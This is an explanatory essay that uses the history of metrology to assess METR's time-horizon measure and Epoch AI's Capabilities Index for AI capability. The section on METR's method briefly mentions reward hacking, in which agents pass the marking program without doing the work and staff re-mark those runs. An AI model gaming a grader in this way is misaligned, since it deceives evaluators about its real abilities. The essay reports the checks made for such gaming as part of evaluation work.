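# What metrology teaches about building trustworthy units for AI capability

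## How measurements come to be trusted: units, reference standards, calibration and uncertainty

Metrology is the science of measurement. Metrologists work out how large a unit is, how to reproduce it in many places, and how far measurements in that unit can be trusted. Most people see evidence of this work only in the stickers on petrol pumps and shop scales.

Since 2025, researchers have proposed units for the capability of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, a quantity with which metrology has little experience. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates such systems, expresses capability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that METR predicts an AI agent will complete half the time. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many tests into a single figure per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It is an open question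 whether these numbers can be relied on in the way that measurements of length or temperature are. Metrologists took about two centuries to answer that question for length and mass.

### From local measures to a shared metre

In eighteenth-century France the length of an ell of cloth depended on the town where the merchant sold it. Nobles controlled the weights and measures of their own fiefs, and the reformers of the 1790s faced as many as 800 different units, according to National Geographic's *The French Revolution not only toppled a king* (2020). Physics World's *The evolution of the metre* (2025) estimates 250,000, varying by profession as well as town. The two counts are compatible if the smaller one is of unit names and the larger one is of the sizes those names stood for.

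Measures also changed over time. *The origins of the metric system in France and the Metre Convention* (Débarbat and Quinn, 2019) reports that by 1746 discrepancies in the ell used by cloth merchants at Nantes had reached the Academy of Sciences. Twenty years later Louis XV ordered some sixty copies of a reference toise, a rod just under two metres long, for distribution to courts around the kingdom. Good copies did not displace the local measures, and in 1789 the lists of grievances that communities sent to the Estates General still asked for uniformity.

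The Academy took the unit from nature. It set the metre at one ten-millionth of the distance from the pole to the equator, and two astronomers, Delambre and Méchain, surveyed the meridian from Dunkirk to Barcelona to determine that length. The kilogram was defined from the metre, as the mass of a cubic decimetre of water. On 22 June 1799 officials placed a platinum metre and a platinum kilogram in the National Archives.

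From then on the platinum standard defined the metre, whatever the Earth's true dimensions. In 1840 the physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot used an extension of the survey into Spain to question the length of the 1799 metre. The Bureau des longitudes, the state's astronomical office, replied that the 1799 commission had settled the length and that nobody should ever change it. Changing the metre with each better survey would have made every earlier measurement obsolete. Shops took longer to adopt the new units. Napoleon brought back customary names and subdivisions for retail trade in 1812, and the metric system did not become the only legal one in France until 1840.

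By then other countries were adopting it too, mostly from copies of copies. The Conservatoire des arts et métiers in Paris checked foreign standards against its own bars rather than the platinum metre in the Archives. That was good enough for trade but not for geodesists, whose surveys crossed borders. In 1867 their conference in Berlin called for a new prototype and an international bureau to look after it. Seventeen states signed the resulting treaty, the Metre Convention, in Paris on 20 May 1875.

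The delegates had argued mainly about whether the new bureau should be permanent. Britain objected to the cost and the precedent. The Dutch delegate thought a permanent institute would attract poor staff, since little interesting work would remain once the new standards existed. Débarbat and Quinn describe how a French declaration in favour of permanence carried the vote. The treaty created the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), under a General Conference in which each state has one vote. This gave the units a custodian and a procedure for changing them, which is still in use. The conference must meet at least every six years, and it last met in October 2026 (BIPM, *28th meeting of the CGPM*, 2026). In 1889 the first conference adopted new platinum-iridium prototypes, which the bureau's scientists had picked because they closely matched the ones in the Archives, and member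 states drew lots for the copies.

Only a few people can consult an object kept in a vault, and the object can change, as the kilogram prototype apparently did relative to its copies. In 1983 the General Conference redefined the metre through the speed of light. On 20 May 2019 a wider revision of the International System of Units (SI) also replaced the metal kilogram with a definition based on an exact value for the Planck constant, a fixed quantity of quantum physics. Any laboratory with the right apparatus can now realise a kilogram without needing a copy from Paris.

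The redefinition of the kilogram deliberately changed very little for anyone with a scale. BIPM's *SI Brochure* explains that the chosen value of the constant kept the new kilogram continuous with the old one. MacTutor's *The history of measurement* notes that each redefinition of the metre likewise stayed as close as possible to the length of 1799. The definition of a unit can therefore change completely, provided that somebody measures the old reference against the new one before the switch.

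### The words metrologists use

Most of the terms have official definitions in OIML's *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2012), usually called the VIM. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) maintains the VIM on behalf of eight international organisations. The 2012 edition is the third, and a draft of the fourth went out for a vote between April and July 2026, as ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026) shows.

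Measurement starts with specifying the measurand, which the JCGM's entry defines as the "quantity intended to be measured". The vocabulary's second edition had defined it as the quantity *subject to* measurement. The essay *In a measurement, a most basic concept is "measurand"* traces the change to a division of labour, in which the end user sets the goal and the analyst assigns the value. For example, an engineer may need the length of a steel rod at 20 °C when the workshop is at 23 °C. The rod has expanded slightly, so someone has to correct the measured length to get the measurand. If the measurand doesn't specify a temperature, two people can both measure the rod perfectly and still disagree about its length.

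A unit is an agreed quantity that people compare with others of the same kind to express their ratio as a number. Three kilograms, for example, means three times the mass of one kilogram. A reference standard is the object, material or procedure that fixes the size of the unit and against which people check their instruments. The VIM's general term is "measurement standard", which must have a stated value and a stated uncertainty. The platinum bar of 1799 was a standard in this sense, and so is a laser of known wavelength.

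Calibration compares an instrument with a standard, and the JCGM's definition divides it into two steps. The first step establishes the relation between the standard's value and the instrument's reading, with the uncertainties of both. For example, a scale might show 1.005 kg when a one-kilogram standard weight is on the pan. In the second step, the user applies that relation to infer the mass of an unknown object from a reading, here by subtracting five grams from readings near one kilogram. Changing the scale until it shows 1.000 kg is a different operation, called "adjustment", which has its own entry in NPL India's *Thesaurus* of VIM terms. The distinction matters because an inaccurate instrument can still be useful if its users know the size of the error.

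The JCGM's entry on *metrological traceability* requires a "documented unbroken chain of calibrations" linking a result to a reference, and each calibration contributes to the uncertainty. Without a common reference, two results can't be meaningfully compared. Hall (2026), in *Editorial for Special Issue "Metrological Traceability"*, treats this as the basis of the subject, explaining that metrologists characterise measurands against references so that people can compare results.

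Uncertainty has been the hardest word to define. The third edition of the JCGM's vocabulary defines it as a non-negative parameter that describes how widely the values one could reasonably attribute to the measurand are spread. For the fourth edition, one of the JCGM's two working groups wanted the plainer "doubt about the value of the measurand that remains after making a measurement". According to the minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), two-thirds of some 450 respondents at a webinar liked the new wording, but half of all respondents wanted more justification for it, and the vocabulary group kept the old definition in its draft. Under either wording, uncertainty differs from error, which is the difference between a reading and a reference value. If the reference value is the true value, nobody knows the error exactly, or they would correct for it, so a laboratory states an uncertainty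 to describe the error that may remain.

Laboratories usually state uncertainty as an interval. According to IAS (2022), a body that accredits calibration laboratories, a coverage interval contains the true value with a stated probability, and a laboratory multiplies its basic uncertainty figure by a coverage factor to get a wider one. A factor of two commonly gives about 95%. The basic figure comes from an uncertainty budget, which lists every known source of error, the size of each, and their combined effect.

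Reproducibility is how closely results agree when the location, staff or equipment changes. A laboratory that repeats a measurement ten times on the same equipment tests only repeatability, which is a weaker property because a faulty balance can give the same wrong reading every time.

### From a shop scale to the Planck constant

A customer puts a bag of apples on a shop scale and the display shows 1.000 kg. Trust in that reading starts with an inspector, who has tested the scale with a known weight. A calibration laboratory compared that weight with a better one of its own, which it had checked against an even better one. The national metrology institute calibrates the best of these weights. In the United Kingdom this is the National Physical Laboratory, which maintains the country's standards and supplies traceability to the SI "at stated levels of confidence" (NPL, *The role of national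 metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning*).

The OIML, the treaty organisation for legal metrology, publishes model regulations for scales and for graded classes of weights. For a scale with five-gram divisions, its limits give a chain roughly like this one:

| Link | Compared with | Uncertainty at 1 kg (about 95% coverage) |
|---|---|---|
| Shop scale | Inspector's weight (class M1) | May be wrong by up to 2.5 g when first verified |
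| Inspector's weight | Laboratory weight (class F1) | At most about 17 mg |
| Laboratory weight | Higher-grade weight (class E2) | At most about 1.7 mg |
| Higher-grade weight | National standard | At most about 0.5 mg |
| National standard | Internationally agreed kilogram | Slightly more than 0.04 mg |
| Internationally agreed kilogram | Experiments that realise the definition | 0.04 mg |
| Definition of the kilogram | Planck constant | None, because the value is exact |

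The greengrocer's scale has a permitted error, while the other links have a calculated uncertainty, because nobody draws up an uncertainty budget for each greengrocer. Each link's figure also includes the uncertainty of the links above it, so the figures can only grow down the chain. They grow by a factor of about 60,000 from the agreed kilogram to the apples, but the scale is still accurate enough for selling apples.

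The experiments near the top of the chain turn a constant into a mass. One of them is the Kibble balance, which holds up a weight with the magnetic force on a coil and works in two stages. In the first, a current *I* through the coil balances the weight, so that *mg* = *IBL*, where *m* is the mass, *g* the local acceleration of gravity, *B* the magnetic field and *L* the length of the wire. The product *BL* is very hard to measure directly. In the second stage the operators move the coil through the same field at speed *v* and record the voltage *U* that this induces, *U* = *BLv*. Dividing one equation by the other removes *BL* and leaves

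*m* = *UI* / *gv*.

Quantum standards for voltage and resistance express the product of voltage and current, *UI*, as the Planck constant multiplied by frequencies, which clocks can measure extremely well. The traceability chain branches here because speed and gravity require separate traceable measurements.

A second method has almost nothing in common with the first. Physicists measure the volume of a nearly perfect silicon sphere and use X-rays to measure the spacing of its atoms. From these they calculate the number of atoms, then multiply by the mass of one atom, which they know in terms of the Planck constant, to get the sphere's mass.

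National institutes' separate realisations of the kilogram do not yet agree as well as they should. BIPM's *Dissémination de la seconde valeur de consensus du kilogramme* (2022) explains that, for now, the institutes all work from one Consensus Value, until the scatter between their realisations becomes small enough. The kilogram's exact definition did not by itself produce agreement between laboratories. They had to compare results, acknowledge the scatter and settle on a common value with a stated uncertainty.

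As the JCGM notes in its definition of traceability, a complete chain also doesn't guarantee that a measurement is good enough for its purpose. The greengrocer's scale is traceable to the Planck constant, but it is too imprecise to weigh medicines safely.

### Units and scores

Unlike a test score, a unit does not depend on one particular instrument. A surveyor can replace a steel tape with a laser and report the same distance in metres, within the stated uncertainty. The kilogram can likewise be realised by an electrical method or an atomic one. This independence is a unit's main protection against mistakes, because when two good instruments disagree, their users know that something is wrong.

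A score has no such protection. If an examiner replaces twenty hard questions with twenty easy ones, every candidate's mark goes up, although none of them has learned anything. Neither paper gives the correct mark, because no standard outside the papers defines what a mark is worth. Seventy per cent on one test may not represent the same level of ability as seventy per cent on another, although the matching percentages make it look that way.

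A measurement can be reliable even when the quantity is defined by the procedure used to measure it. To find the Rockwell hardness of a metal, a technician presses a tip of specified shape into it with a specified force and reads off the depth. A different tip would give a different number, yet laboratories that calibrate their machines on reference blocks get results that agree. The definition of traceability covers such cases, since a measurement procedure can itself serve as the reference. ISO/IEC's draft also continues to count ordinal properties, which can be ranked but have no defined differences or ratios, as measurable quantities. A scale of AI capability could therefore fall well short of the standard set by the kilogram and still count as measurement.

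A measurement's unit is not enough to classify it. METR reports its time horizon in minutes and hours, and the minute is as well founded as any unit, but what the result shows about an AI system depends on the tasks METR chose and the people it timed.

### What AI evaluators test, and why policy wants a number

A model is a trained program, such as one that takes in text and produces text. An agent is a model inside a scaffold, the software that lets it use tools such as a web browser or a command line and work through many steps without a person guiding each one. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, call benchmarking the de facto method of AI evaluation. They describe how evaluators give different models the same static dataset, combine benchmarks into suites for a broader picture, and publish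 the rankings on leaderboards. Developers then tune their models to the test. Eventually the benchmark saturates, meaning that the best models solve nearly all of its tasks and it can no longer tell them apart. Evaluators then write a harder benchmark, on which scores start low again and can't be directly compared with the old ones. Much of the appeal of a capability unit is that it might make scores from the old and new benchmarks comparable.

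The other source of demand is policy. Legislators want to put the heaviest duties on the most capable systems, and several AI developers have promised stronger safeguards once their models reach certain levels of capability. Both need a way to tell when a system has reached the relevant level. For lack of one, the European Union's AI Act uses a proxy, presuming that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Benchmarks have not met this need. Schwartz and colleagues, five of whom are from the National Physical Laboratory, observe that they inform minimum performance thresholds but rarely define what counts as adequate in a given policy context.

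Metrologists have only recently taken an interest in AI. The JCGM's working group on uncertainty held a workshop on AI in November 2025, which concluded, among other things, that the two fields still need a shared terminology. NPL argues that metrology institutes can bring traceability and independence to AI testing, but concedes that metrology's thoroughness makes it hard to move quickly and that the institutes lack the money and staff of large technology companies. No organisation does for AI capability what the BIPM does for mass, and the available units come from the same organisations that do the measuring.

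Five questions, all of them familiar from the history of length and mass, apply to any such unit:

1. Are equal steps on the scale equal amounts of capability, in the way that the second kilogram is as much as the first?
2. Does the reference stay put, so that a figure from this year means what it will mean in three years' time?
3. Does the stated uncertainty count all the important sources of error, or only the ones that are easy to calculate?
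4. Would another laboratory, with its own staff, tasks and equipment, get the same number for the same system?
5. Is the measurement good enough to decide on which side of a legal or company threshold a system falls?

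## First view: measure AI by the length of the human tasks it can complete

Researchers disagree about whether AI capability can have a unit. METR's time horizon uses a familiar one, measuring AI systems by how long the tasks they can complete take humans. Anyone who has run a project describes jobs by how long they take, and a minister who has never written code understands the difference between a ten-minute fix and a week's work.

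*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed the measure because AI systems were improving quickly on benchmarks, but it remained unclear what the scores meant in the real world. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed in about half its attempts at tasks that take a skilled person two hours, more often at shorter tasks and less often at longer ones. Cotra, who works at METR, calls the time horizon the most useful framework for making benchmark performance intuitive in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

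### A scale outside the test

Item response theory, the statistics behind many school and university entrance tests, makes scores less dependent on a particular set of questions. Its models use who solved which questions to estimate test takers' abilities and the questions' difficulties together, on one scale. But that scale has no natural zero. A statistician can add ten to every ability and every difficulty without changing any predictions, so an outsider can't interpret an ability of 14 on its own.

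Human working time fills this gap. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) treat METR's method as item response theory with human time added, and say its key idea is to anchor capability to an external scale. They cite a precedent, the Lexile Framework for reading, which American schools use to match children with books.

The psychologist A. Jackson Stenner and colleagues defined the Lexile, a unit of reading difficulty, as a thousandth of the difference between beginners' primers and an encyclopedia, much as a degree Celsius was once a hundredth of the interval between freezing and boiling water. A computer estimates the difficulty of other texts from sentence length and word rarity. A reader's score is the difficulty of texts they should understand about 75% of, so a teacher can use it to choose suitable books. METR similarly scores an AI model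 by the length of the tasks it should complete 50% of the time. The main practical difference is that a computer can rate a book in seconds, while METR has to find out how long each task takes people.

An external scale also lets evaluators replace the test. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* explains that this matters for forecasting because nobody can predict the benchmark scores of AI systems in 2035 when benchmarks hard enough to challenge them don't exist yet. Even systems from 2019 and 2025 are hard to compare on one ordinary test. GPT-2 could barely write a coherent paragraph, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet could write complex programs in one go, so a test that GPT-2 could partly pass would be trivial for Claude. Both models have a horizon on METR's scale, and when systems outgrow the longest tasks, METR can add longer ones and time people on them.

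Metrologists extend the temperature scale in a similar way. The international scale relies on platinum thermometers up to the freezing point of silver, about 962 °C. Laboratories measure higher temperatures from the light that a hot object gives off. Both methods give degrees because the definition of the scale joins them at a known temperature. METR uses human time to connect short tasks to long ones, so human time has to mean the same thing for a four-minute task as for a forty-hour one.

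### How METR gets from tasks to success rates

METR starts with a suite of tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced the version it used for most of this year. According to Nguyen and Fithian, that version has 228 tasks in 79 families, and typical instructions are to implement a function or train a classifier. Each task comes with written instructions, a place to submit the answer and a program that marks it.

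The tasks have to be self-contained, so that neither the person nor the agent needs to know the history of a project. The parts of each task also have to depend on one another. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one and finish in an hour. A better example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

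Next, METR pays professionals to do the tasks and times them. They have about five years' relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. About four people attempt a typical task. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three engineers need one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, which is two, so METR would call this a two-hour task. The ordinary average would be two hours and twenty minutes. The geometric mean is less affected by one very slow attempt, and it counts halving and doubling the time as equally large changes, which suits a scale on which METR compares tasks by ratio. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times and relied on an expert's estimate.

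Then the agents attempt the same tasks. METR first tries the new model on a small separate set of tasks, to choose a scaffold that suits it and fix failures unrelated to ability. The agent then gets six independent runs at each task in the main suite, with a limit on how much text it may process. METR's staff check the results for reward hacking, in which an agent passes the marking program without doing the work, and re-mark any runs where they find it. A thousand or so runs take a day in theory, but the whole process takes METR at least one or two weeks because equipment breaks and some tasks need repair.

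The data for each agent are the human time for each task and the number of the agent's runs that succeeded. The calculation does not use the time the agent took.

### The curve, with GPT-5 as an example

METR fits a falling curve to that list. Its equation is

*p* = σ(β(ln *h* − ln *t*)).

Here *p* is the predicted probability that the agent completes a task, *t* is the time the task takes a human expert, and *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon. The positive number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and ln is the natural logarithm. The logistic function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)), with *e* ≈ 2.718, turns *x* into a probability between 0 and 1. METR knows *t* for each task and whether the agent succeeded, and it finds the *h* and β that best fit these results, giving less weight to large families of similar tasks.

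When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is one half, as the definition requires. Since ln *h* − ln *t* is the logarithm of *h*/*t*, the prediction depends only on the ratio of the two times, so they can be in minutes or hours as long as both use the same unit.

The same curve gives horizons at other success rates. A probability of 80% means odds of four to one, which the curve reaches when (*h*/*t*)^β = 4. Solving for *t* gives the 80% horizon:

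*t*₈₀ = *h*(1/4)^(1/β).

In August 2025 METR published a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5 and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted at the time. METR has since changed its suite and corrected its analysis, so these are historical figures, but they are enough to recover the whole curve. With *h* = 137 minutes and *t*₈₀ = 25 minutes,

β = ln 4 / ln(137/25) ≈ 1.386/1.701 ≈ 0.81.

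For a task that takes an expert eight hours, or 480 minutes, the logarithm of 137/480 is about −1.25. Multiplying by β gives −1.02, and σ(−1.02) is about 0.26. GPT-5 would therefore have had a predicted 26% chance of completing a full day's task. Other lengths follow in the same way:

| Time a human expert needs | GPT-5's predicted success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
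| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

The odds of success fall gradually as tasks get longer. Each doubling of task length multiplies them by 2^(−β), here about 0.57. GPT-5 sometimes completed tasks much longer than its horizon and sometimes failed at much shorter ones.

A predicted 50% success rate on two-hour tasks could mean that an agent has an even chance at each task, or that it always completes half of them and never completes the rest. METR found that GPT-5 was somewhere in between. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the remainder. Running GPT-5 again would therefore not have helped on many tasks. Most of the uncertainty about whether it would succeed came from not knowing which kind of task it had been given.

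METR uses a 50% success rate because the middle of the curve relating success to task length is much easier to locate than the ends. For the same reason, toxicologists traditionally report a poison's strength as the dose that kills half the test animals. Few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time, but a horizon at a higher success rate is harder to measure. At 99%, the formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of about half a minute, but that figure comes almost entirely from the assumed shape of the curve. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a handful of faulty tasks could spoil the result.

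The 80% figure gives some protection against reading too much into the 50% figure, but the two are less independent than they look. METR's standard method estimates a separate slope, β, for each agent. Nguyen and Fithian report that a version with one β for all agents predicts held-out results better. If all agents share the same slope, each agent's 80% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon, about 18% at GPT-5's slope, and both horizons must double at the same rate. METR finds that the trends in the two horizons are very similar.

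### What a time horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a human, though it is commonly misread as the time an agent can work unattended. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, partly because they often write in one attempt what a programmer would reach by trial and error. An agent might finish a two-hour task in twenty minutes, or keep running for ten hours on a task that a person could do in one.

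The horizon also doesn't measure the share of jobs or working hours that AI can automate. An eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can replace an employee for a day, and METR gives several reasons why. The people it times are new to each task, so their times are comparable to those of a new hire or freelance contractor. Someone who knew the project would often be faster. The suite also covers only a few technical fields. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but at different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that can't be scored automatically. Agents did worse on the messier tasks in the original study, and in later work their results dropped substantially when METR judged the whole piece of work instead of relying on automatic scoring.

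These limits belong in the definition of the measurand. Nguyen and Fithian define the time horizon relative to a distribution of tasks, the population from which the suite is supposed to be a sample. A two-hour horizon reported without that distribution is incomplete, like the length of a steel rod reported without its temperature. When METR released Time Horizon 1.1, it acknowledged that the new mix of tasks slightly changed the quantity it was estimating, and that it needed to define the distribution better.

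GPT-5's time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes meant that METR expected the model to succeed about half the time on self-contained, automatically marked technical tasks that took a skilled newcomer that long. This explanation is longer than the headline figure, but policymakers can still understand it more easily than a score of 70% on a named benchmark, and critics have a specific claim to check.

### The trend from 2019 to late 2026

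METR's supporters rely less on the horizon of any one model than on how fast horizons grow. Kwa and colleagues plotted models by release date and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. This result is not built into the method. As Nguyen and Fithian stress, METR uses release dates only when it draws the chart, after it has estimated every horizon. METR also fitted a straight line and a hyperbola to the data up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better than either.

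Growth then sped up. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. After the January 2026 revision of the suite, *METR Time Horizons* calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from roughly threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

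That slowdown had not happened by November. METR's latest estimate comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November. The old suite had become too easy, and since May METR had warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The update combined 222 of the old tasks with 36 harder ones, the longest of which would take a person about 200 hours. *ИИ уже обгоняет программистов. Но есть одна проблема, которую не решить кодом* (Antipov, 2026), a report for the Russian site SecurityLab, gives the new doubling time as 3.6 months for models up to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The 95% interval runs from 2.1 to 4.9 months.

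A doubling time of 3.6 months is again about tenfold growth a year. The interval is wide, with ends that correspond to roughly fivefold and fiftyfold growth a year. Even the slow end is faster than the seven-month trend, which comes to a little over threefold. The evidence is therefore stronger for an acceleration than for any exact rate.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. That is longer than Cotra expected in January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Cotra calculated that the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but guessed 24 hours to allow for a possible acceleration, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. A working week is about 40 hours, roughly twice what the trend implied.

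The growth rate is also more trustworthy than the individual horizons METR calculates it from. If every human time in the suite were twice the true value, every horizon would double too, but the doubling time would stay the same. In the same way, a ruler printed slightly too small gives wrong lengths but correct ratios. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested this by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while individual horizons changed much more. The doubling time would be wrong, however, if the percentage error in human times grew with task length. That could happen if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest engineers, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to rule this out.

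### A Keeling Curve for AI

In 1958 the chemist Charles David Keeling began measuring carbon dioxide in the air at Mauna Loa in Hawaii. The resulting graph, the Keeling Curve, became the best-known evidence that people were changing the atmosphere. Nguyen and Fithian recount that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt has compared METR's time-horizon chart to it. Keeling's measurements showed a rapid rise and gave governments a basis for their strategy, and Steinhardt thinks METR's chart could do the same for the risks of AI.

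The comparison shows what METR's supporters value most. Carbon dioxide concentration can't be used to predict how much a particular harvest will suffer, but it is useful because it is one number that an independent body can publish regularly and that people with different opinions can all refer to. People have begun to use the time horizon in the same way. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes it as a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a large review of the science of AI capabilities and risks. Nguyen and Fithian credit the chart with helping to start the campaign for slower AI development, whose supporters include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

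METR uses the trend to forecast AI capabilities. When it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR first checked whether the model fitted the historical pattern. It then extended the trend and compared the predicted capabilities with its threat models (accounts of how an AI system could cause serious harm). A regular trend makes this kind of early warning possible, while a benchmark that will saturate within the year gives forecasters much less to extrapolate.

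Nguyen and Fithian object that Keeling plotted a physical quantity, whereas the time horizon is a statistical estimate that others can criticise and improve. But Keeling also measured carbon dioxide indirectly. His instrument recorded how much infrared light the air absorbed, and he converted the readings by comparing them with bottled gases of known composition. Another laboratory could check the composition of those gases by an independent method. METR's nearest equivalent to the gases is a set of tasks with human times attached, and no independent method exists for finding out how capable GPT-5 "really" was.

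This doesn't make Steinhardt's comparison wrong, since it is mainly about what a public curve can do for policy. But it does mean that the same confidence in the time horizon has to come from other evidence, such as how well it predicts results on new tasks.

### Weaker results on tasks that need judgment

The November update also included tasks without checkable answers, where the models' results were much less impressive. Antipov reports that on well-defined programming and optimisation problems, METR often could not find experts who did better than the best models. The models' advantage shrank quickly when they had to choose a promising line of research, assess somebody else's work or decide without being able to test the answer.

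In one experiment, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI that its researchers could use. Its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. The models kept proposing conventional tests with automatic marking, even when METR explicitly asked for something else. However, METR had rated every model's designs "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, and it now rated Opus 5.5's designs "borderline above the bar".

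METR also had models mark such designs. The models' marks agreed fairly well with the researchers' when the designer was a weaker model, but they gave overly high marks to designs by models as strong as themselves or stronger. On a scale from zero to one, Opus 5.5 marked some of GPT-6 Astra's work 0.2 higher on average than the human expert did. This is a problem for anyone hoping to have AI systems mark tasks that programs can't.

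A third experiment had models score critiques of philosophical arguments. Here METR used human time differently, measuring how well experts' scores agree when they have a fixed number of minutes to think. The best models did better than the estimated level for experts with five minutes, but no public model matched experts with fifteen. Because nobody passes or fails this task, these results are not 50% time horizons, and "between five and fifteen minutes" is not on the same scale as "a working week". The experiment does suggest that human time can still be used to measure AI where no answer key exists.

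The gap probably exists because of how developers train their models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best when a computer can tell at once whether an attempt succeeded. A computer can quickly test code or check a proof, but finding out whether a research direction was a good choice can take months. METR's original suite consists of tasks that a program can score, so it samples the kind of work on which training has been most effective.

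Evidence from companies' own use of AI supports the same conclusion. In the week of METR's update, OpenAI reported that its models did worse on the real work its employees gave them than on the easier, checkable tasks in METR's original suite. Faisal also describes a calculation that the author Ramez Naam made from internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At an 80% success rate, Naam estimated the horizon on real work at about nine minutes for Google and sixteen for OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher, or roughly five and eleven hours. Those ratios depend on how Naam adjusted the data and extended METR's trend, and people disagree about what the gap means. But the gap is too large to use the published horizon as an estimate of what an agent will do in an office.

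METR has not produced a growth rate for tasks that require judgment comparable to the 3.6-month figure. It has only a few of these tasks, and experts estimated the human times for 31 of the 36 tasks it added in November. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more open-ended evaluations but said much more work was needed.

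## Second view: combine many benchmarks into one statistical scale

METR's method depends on timing people, which gets harder as tasks get longer because few organisations can pay several engineers to spend 200 hours each on the same problem. Supporters of a statistical index would skip the timing and use the many benchmark scores that AI developers and independent testers have already published. They think evaluators mainly need a way to put those scores on one scale.

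*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) introduced such a scale, which Epoch AI now maintains as the Epoch Capabilities Index. The paper combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. These range from school arithmetic to research mathematics and include programming, video and creative writing, so they cover many more subjects than METR's suite. The method doesn't require timing humans, and the calculation takes a few seconds. Google DeepMind, whose models are among those ranked, funded the work, and two of its researchers were co-authors.

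The index can also remain usable after some of its benchmarks saturate, as long as enough models are tested on both an old benchmark and its replacement. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both get almost everything right on WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common sense, although o3 is the better model. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, can't distinguish GPT from GPT-2 because both would score zero.

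A single number would be of little use if every benchmark ranked the models differently. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Benchmarks from different fields agreed nearly as well (0.68) as those from the same field (0.79). Some of this agreement arises because newer models are better at almost everything, but the index is meant to track that general improvement.

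### One equation for models and benchmarks

The index gives each model a capability, much as chess players have ratings. It also gives each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale, which Epoch AI compares to the ratings of chess puzzles. The equation is

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α_b(*C*_m − *D*_b)).

Here *C*_m is the capability of model *m*, *D*_b is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, α_b is the benchmark's slope, and σ is the logistic function that METR also uses. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

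The slope depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them, so the slope is steep. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more points of capability on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and about 35 on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models whose capability is close to the benchmark's difficulty, while WeirdML works over a wider range.

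METR's equation has almost the same form, with the logarithm of human time in place of the benchmark's difficulty. METR can therefore find out how hard a task is before any AI system attempts it, while Epoch has to infer difficulty from the scores of the models it is trying to rank.

Both methods draw on item response theory. An exam board can compare candidates who sat different exams by repeating some of last year's questions in this year's exam. The results on the shared questions then show whether the new questions are harder. Ho and colleagues used only average scores, because many benchmarks don't publish results for individual questions. MMLU, a test with about 16,000 questions, therefore gives one number per model.

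This let them include many more benchmarks. But, as they acknowledge, splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty and reporting them separately would roughly double its weight, even though no question had changed.

### Comparing two models that never took the same test

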